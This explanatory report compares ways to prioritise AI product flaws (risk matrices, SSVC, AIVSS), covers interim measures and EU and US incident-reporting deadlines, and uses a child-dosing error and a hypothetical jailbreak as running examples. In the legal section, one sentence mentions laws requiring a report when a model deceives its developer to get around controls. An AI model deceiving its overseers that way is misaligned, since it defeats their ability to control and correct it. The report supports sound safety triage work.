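A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell gives a priority such as low, medium or high. The matrix in the table has three bands on each side. The dosing flaw has about a 33% chance of seriously injuring at least one child in a given month, which puts it in the middle band for both likelihood and severity and makes it a medium priority. The jailbreak, which is very unlikely but catastrophic, and the lost messages, which are certain but trivial, are also rated medium.

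Ties are the milder problem. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In one example, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each at 0.5. A flaw that is high on one and low on the other is medium, and a flaw that is low on both is low. Suppose more severe flaws are rarer, so that the two numbers always add up to 0.75:

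| | Probability | Severity | Product | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Flaw B | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |

The matrix ranks flaw A above flaw B, although flaw B has about twice the expected harm. It also misorders every other pair on that line that it rates differently, so choosing at random would do better. AI flaws may well follow a similar pattern, because developers try to catch anything both common and severe before release, which leaves mostly common mild flaws and rare severe ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives a real example, taken from Cox, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

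Cox also proved a theorem that limits how a risk matrix can assign priorities, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains in plain terms. If every top-priority risk must have a higher expected harm than every bottom-priority one, then no cell in the lowest band for probability or severity can have top priority. The lowest probability band includes chances very close to zero, so even its most severe cell contains some risks with almost no expected harm. A designer who wants rare catastrophes at the top therefore has to accept that some top-priority risks will have no more expected harm than some bottom-priority ones.

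Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, replies that matrices are still useful for keeping a workshop on track, making ratings somewhat more consistent and starting arguments that can be more useful than the ratings. Talbot accepts most of Cox's findings within their limits, but objects that critics test a poorly defined matrix without considering the information people put into it. Talbot compares this to measuring a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how people use the drug.

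That is a fair defence of the workshop but not of the ranking, because the inputs in Cox's example are exact and the reversal comes from the boundaries between cells. A team that likes the format can limit such reversals by making each band cover a tenfold range and adding the two band numbers to set the priority. The matrix can then rank two flaws in the wrong order only if their expected harms are within a factor of ten. The team should also write the estimates in the cells, to separate flaws that the matrix ties.

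### The branches of SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision-tree method that Carnegie Mellon University developed and CISA adapted. The triager answers a few multiple-choice questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that SSVC gives a label for what to do, whereas CVSS gives a number.

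Each role has its own tree. The closest fit for a model developer is the supplier tree in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation*, which has four questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no sign of an attack, a public demonstration or well-known method, or evidence that real attackers are using it?
- **Utility:** how useful is the flaw to an attacker? It is "laborious", "efficient" or "super effective", depending on whether attackers can automate the attack and how much each target is worth to them.
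- **Technical impact:** does the attacker get partial or total control of the software?
- **Public safety impact:** is it minimal or significant?

These give 36 combinations, each with one of four outcomes. "Defer" means no work for now, "scheduled" means a fix during normal maintenance, "out-of-cycle" means taking people off other projects, and "immediate" means using every available resource. The table condenses all 36 combinations.

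| Exploitation | Minimal safety impact | Significant safety impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | Defer if laborious and partial; out-of-cycle if super effective and total; otherwise scheduled | Scheduled if laborious and partial; otherwise out-of-cycle |
| Public demonstration | Out-of-cycle if super effective, or if efficient and total; otherwise scheduled | Out-of-cycle if laborious and partial; otherwise immediate |
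| Active | Immediate if super effective; otherwise out-of-cycle | Immediate |

Suppose the jailbreak is still secret, attackers could automate it, each target is worth little to them, and it gives them partial control. If its safety impact is significant, its priority is out-of-cycle and rises to immediate on the day someone publishes it. The lost messages involve no attacker and have no safety impact, so the developer can defer fixing them.

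The dosing flaw has no attacker either. A literal reader would answer "none", "laborious", "partial" and "significant", which gives "scheduled", so children would go on getting overdoses until the next routine update. Another reader might count a flaw as "active" if it is already hurting real users, which would make the dosing flaw "immediate". But that reading would also raise the lost messages to "out-of-cycle", the same priority as the jailbreak, because they affect real users too. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticizes SSVC more generally for relying on qualitative questions, which different people may interpret differently.

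A developer could fix this by writing a separate first question for accidents, such as whether the failure has already injured anyone. The method allows such changes. CERT/CC says in its advice on customising trees that two teams can legitimately assign different priorities to the same answers, as long as each documents its choice and applies it consistently. Readers can then see the disagreement in one row of a table, which is harder with a formula.

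CISA (2022) designed its tree for US government bodies and critical infrastructure. The triager again starts with exploitation, then judges whether attackers can automate the attack, whether they gain partial or total control, and how much the flaw affects essential functions and public well-being. The four outcomes are Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend (involve supervisors and fix sooner than usual) and Act (involve leaders and fix as soon as possible). Even if the triager rates exploitation of the dosing flaw as active, the flaw gets only Track. An injury to users counts as "material" harm, and harm counts as "irreversible" only when multiple deaths or something comparably grave is likely. If the pharmacist thought several children were likely to die, the outcome would be Attend.

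In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which uses the same kind of tree to set deadlines for federal agencies to repair software. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether the affected system is open to the public internet, whether attackers can automate the attack and whether they gain total control. Agencies have three days to fix an unlisted flaw that meets the other three conditions. They have 14 days if attackers can't automate the attack, and 60 if attackers also gain only partial control. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, requires matching rules by 7 December 2026. None of the four questions is about whether anyone could get hurt, so the directive would be a poor model for the dosing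 team.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) recommends SSVC over CVSS scores as the basis for sorting dangerous AI capabilities, partly because CVSS accounts too little for how widespread a vulnerability is. But SSVC's supplier tree has the same gap. It would give the dosing flaw the same priority at 40 overdoses a month as at 40,000, so a team still needs the count to order the flaws within each outcome.

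### The unfinished tree for AIVSS

AIVSS 0.8 does not contain a decision tree. OWASP describes SSVC as a parallel effort that will translate AIVSS severity bands into decisions. The draft in CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is visibly unfinished, with a note to write the introduction still in place, but it has a complete table of 27 combinations. It keeps SSVC's exploitation question and its four outcomes, and replaces the other questions with two:

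- **Agentic impact level:** is the system a "copilot" under close human oversight, a "specialist" with autonomy in one field, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems and change its own logic?
- **Systemic impact:** would a compromise be contained, affect a major business function, or threaten public safety or the whole organisation?

CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* derives the first answer from three more tables, which cover how much the agent can do by itself, how it adapts to its surroundings and how predictable it is. CERT/CC recommends rating the whole system periodically instead of rating every flaw, which saves work and avoids new arguments about autonomy with each report.

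But the systemic impact question is about what the agent can affect, so it also describes the system. Two flaws in the same agent will usually differ only in whether anyone has exploited them. A company can use the tree to decide which of its agents to worry about, but the tree is much less help in choosing between two reports about one agent.

The outcome for the dosing assistant, which is a copilot, depends on the triager's interpretation. A triager who thinks the harm is limited to one user and sees no attacker would reach "defer". The outcome is "immediate" if the triager notices that "critical" impact includes physical harm and counts failures that are already happening as active exploitation.

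A separate tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, sorts cases without arithmetic. It lists first the cases in which an assessment has confirmed one of the AI risk factors, then the inconclusive ones, then those nobody has assessed, and sorts each group by CVSS severity. A confirmed factor linked to a low-severity vulnerability therefore comes ahead of an unassessed one linked to a critical vulnerability. That order suits a company planning repairs to systems it knows well, but in triage, where most reports are new, it would leave the least understood flaws until last.

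### Provisional ratings and when to change them

The first rating has to be provisional, and the record should make that obvious. CISA's tree has no "unknown" answer, so the analyst picks the most reasonable assumption based on past events. This keeps reports moving, but a week later nobody may remember which answers were evidence and which were assumptions. CISA asks analysts to put a date on the answer about exploitation because it changes often. A triage team could date every answer and mark the assumed ones. For the dosing flaw, the entry might read:

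- **Expected harm:** 0.4 serious injuries a month, range 0.13 to 1.0
- **Measured:** the failure rate, from 2,000 reruns
- **Assumed:** 5% of wrong answers lead to an overdose, and 1% of overdoses need hospital care
- **Rated:** 5 December, for review by 12 December
- **Would change the order:** a pharmacist's opinion that several days of doses could be fatal

The range of an estimate matters as much as its middle figure. If the ranges for two flaws barely overlap, the team can rank them. If one range lies inside the other, the order could easily change, and a manager who sees only the middle figures, such as 0.4 and 1.0, won't know that.

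Some events should reopen a rating before its review date. OWASP lists new models, tools, memory or outside connections, as well as new attack methods. For the dosing flaw, the team could add a confirmed injury, a second product with the same error, publicity, or a count of wrong doses outside the forecast range. An event that can only make a flaw more serious, such as the publication of a secret jailbreak, should raise the rating automatically. Only a person should be able to lower a rating, and they should have to give a reason.

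Re-rating also has a drawback, because engineers keep dropping half-finished repairs if the order changes every morning. A team can avoid most of this by letting new estimates reorder the waiting work, but interrupting a repair only when the new flaw is several times worse than the one being fixed.

### When an hour of testing is worth the delay

More testing is worth the time if some plausible result would change what the team does. Suppose an hour of tests will show whether the jailbreak works on the most dangerous requests, and the team thinks both outcomes are equally likely. The jailbreak's expected harm is 1.9 serious injuries a month if it works on those requests and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the average is still 1.0.

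Suppose also that an extra instruction won't correct the dosing flaw, so each repair takes ten days, and the engineers can do only one at a time. Without the test, they would fix the jailbreak first, and the dosing flaw would cause about 0.13 serious injuries during the ten-day wait. With the test, half the time they would learn that the jailbreak is the smaller problem and fix the dosing flaw first, and the jailbreak would cause only 0.03 during the wait. The average over both results is 0.08, so the test prevents about 0.05 serious injuries. That is roughly 25 times the 0.002 caused by delaying both repairs for an hour to run it.

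If the dosing fix takes only half a day, the engineers should make it first even if the jailbreak's expected harm is 1.9. An hour spent testing the jailbreak would not help them decide, because no result would change the order.

The team can also use the calculation to choose which test to run. A call to the pharmacist is probably more useful than another 2,000 reruns of the dosing question, because the failure rate is no longer the biggest uncertainty. If someone else can run the test while the engineers start work, the team doesn't have to choose between testing and starting the fix.

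### Interim measures that the team can undo

An interim measure gives the team more time, and if it is easy to reverse, the team can justify it on weaker evidence than a permanent change. The dosing team could switch off the assistant's control of the medicine dispenser, return to an older model version that converts weights correctly, or have the assistant refuse dosing questions that give weights in pounds. The team could also have the assistant show the converted weight and ask the parent to confirm it.

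Refusing to answer is the crudest option. At a failure rate of 0.4%, the assistant would withhold 249 correct answers for every wrong one, and some of those parents would guess or ask another assistant. Asking for confirmation takes each parent a few seconds and would catch some of the errors. If the pharmacist says that a single wrong dose could kill, refusing for a day looks much better.

A reversible measure can still do harm. The government's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 were reversible, yet users lost access to the model for almost three weeks. A team should decide beforehand who will end the measure, when, and on what evidence.

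Developers also disagree about whether a working interim measure should lower a flaw's priority. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* says that a company may not need the permanent fix if the measure lowers the priority to "defer". In CISA's tree, the analyst records available fixes and workarounds, but they don't affect the priority. CERT/CC also gives a good reason for caution, since a firewall rule protects a system only until someone changes the rule, as with the workaround that Anthropic removed in 2025. It adds that updates and rollbacks can bring back a repaired flaw.

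It seems safest to record two priorities for an AI flaw, a lower one with the interim measure in place and a higher one without it. The lower priority determines who works on the flaw this week. The higher one applies again as soon as the measure fails, expires or turns out not to cover a case such as "2 stone 5".

### Legal thresholds and deadlines

Some laws require developers to decide within days whether an event is serious enough to report, so they have to estimate its severity early. As of 5 December 2026, the main rules are as follows.

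| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as a death, serious harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Date has passed, but the high-risk rules it depends on are delayed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | In force; the code is voluntary |
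| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 keeps its original date of 2 August 2026, but for now it probably binds hardly anyone. *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026. The law moved the obligations for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it isn't delayed, but the definition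 of a high-risk system it relies on is in one of the delayed sections.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office is now the sole supervisor of systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive their serious incident reports. This would apply to the dosing assistant if its developer trained its own model.

National Law Review confirms that the duties for general-purpose models have not changed. Under the code, a developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 73 also lets a provider send an incomplete first report. Both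 rules therefore allow provisional estimates if they are submitted on time.

The two state laws have a much higher threshold. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* has similar categories. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk. The main practical difference, highlighted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

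Most of these deadlines start only after an event, so they don't show which flaw to fix first. The jailbreak has the highest expected harm of the three flaws, but neither state law would require the developer to report it until someone used it to cause a catastrophe, or until it led to another listed event, such as a theft of model weights that injures someone. Both laws do require a report, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The developer then has to estimate that risk itself to know whether the deadline applies.

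New York's reporting form requires less information than a triage record. According to IRMI, the form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to include a failure rate or the number of people affected.

The dosing flaw meets neither state's threshold, however many months it lasts, because separate overdoses are not a single catastrophe. The European rules are stricter here. Suppose the assistant runs on a model with systemic risk, and the model's developer has signed the code. If a hospital tells the developer on 5 December that it has admitted a child who was given the assistant's dose, the developer would probably have until 20 December to send a first report, or until 15 December if the child died.
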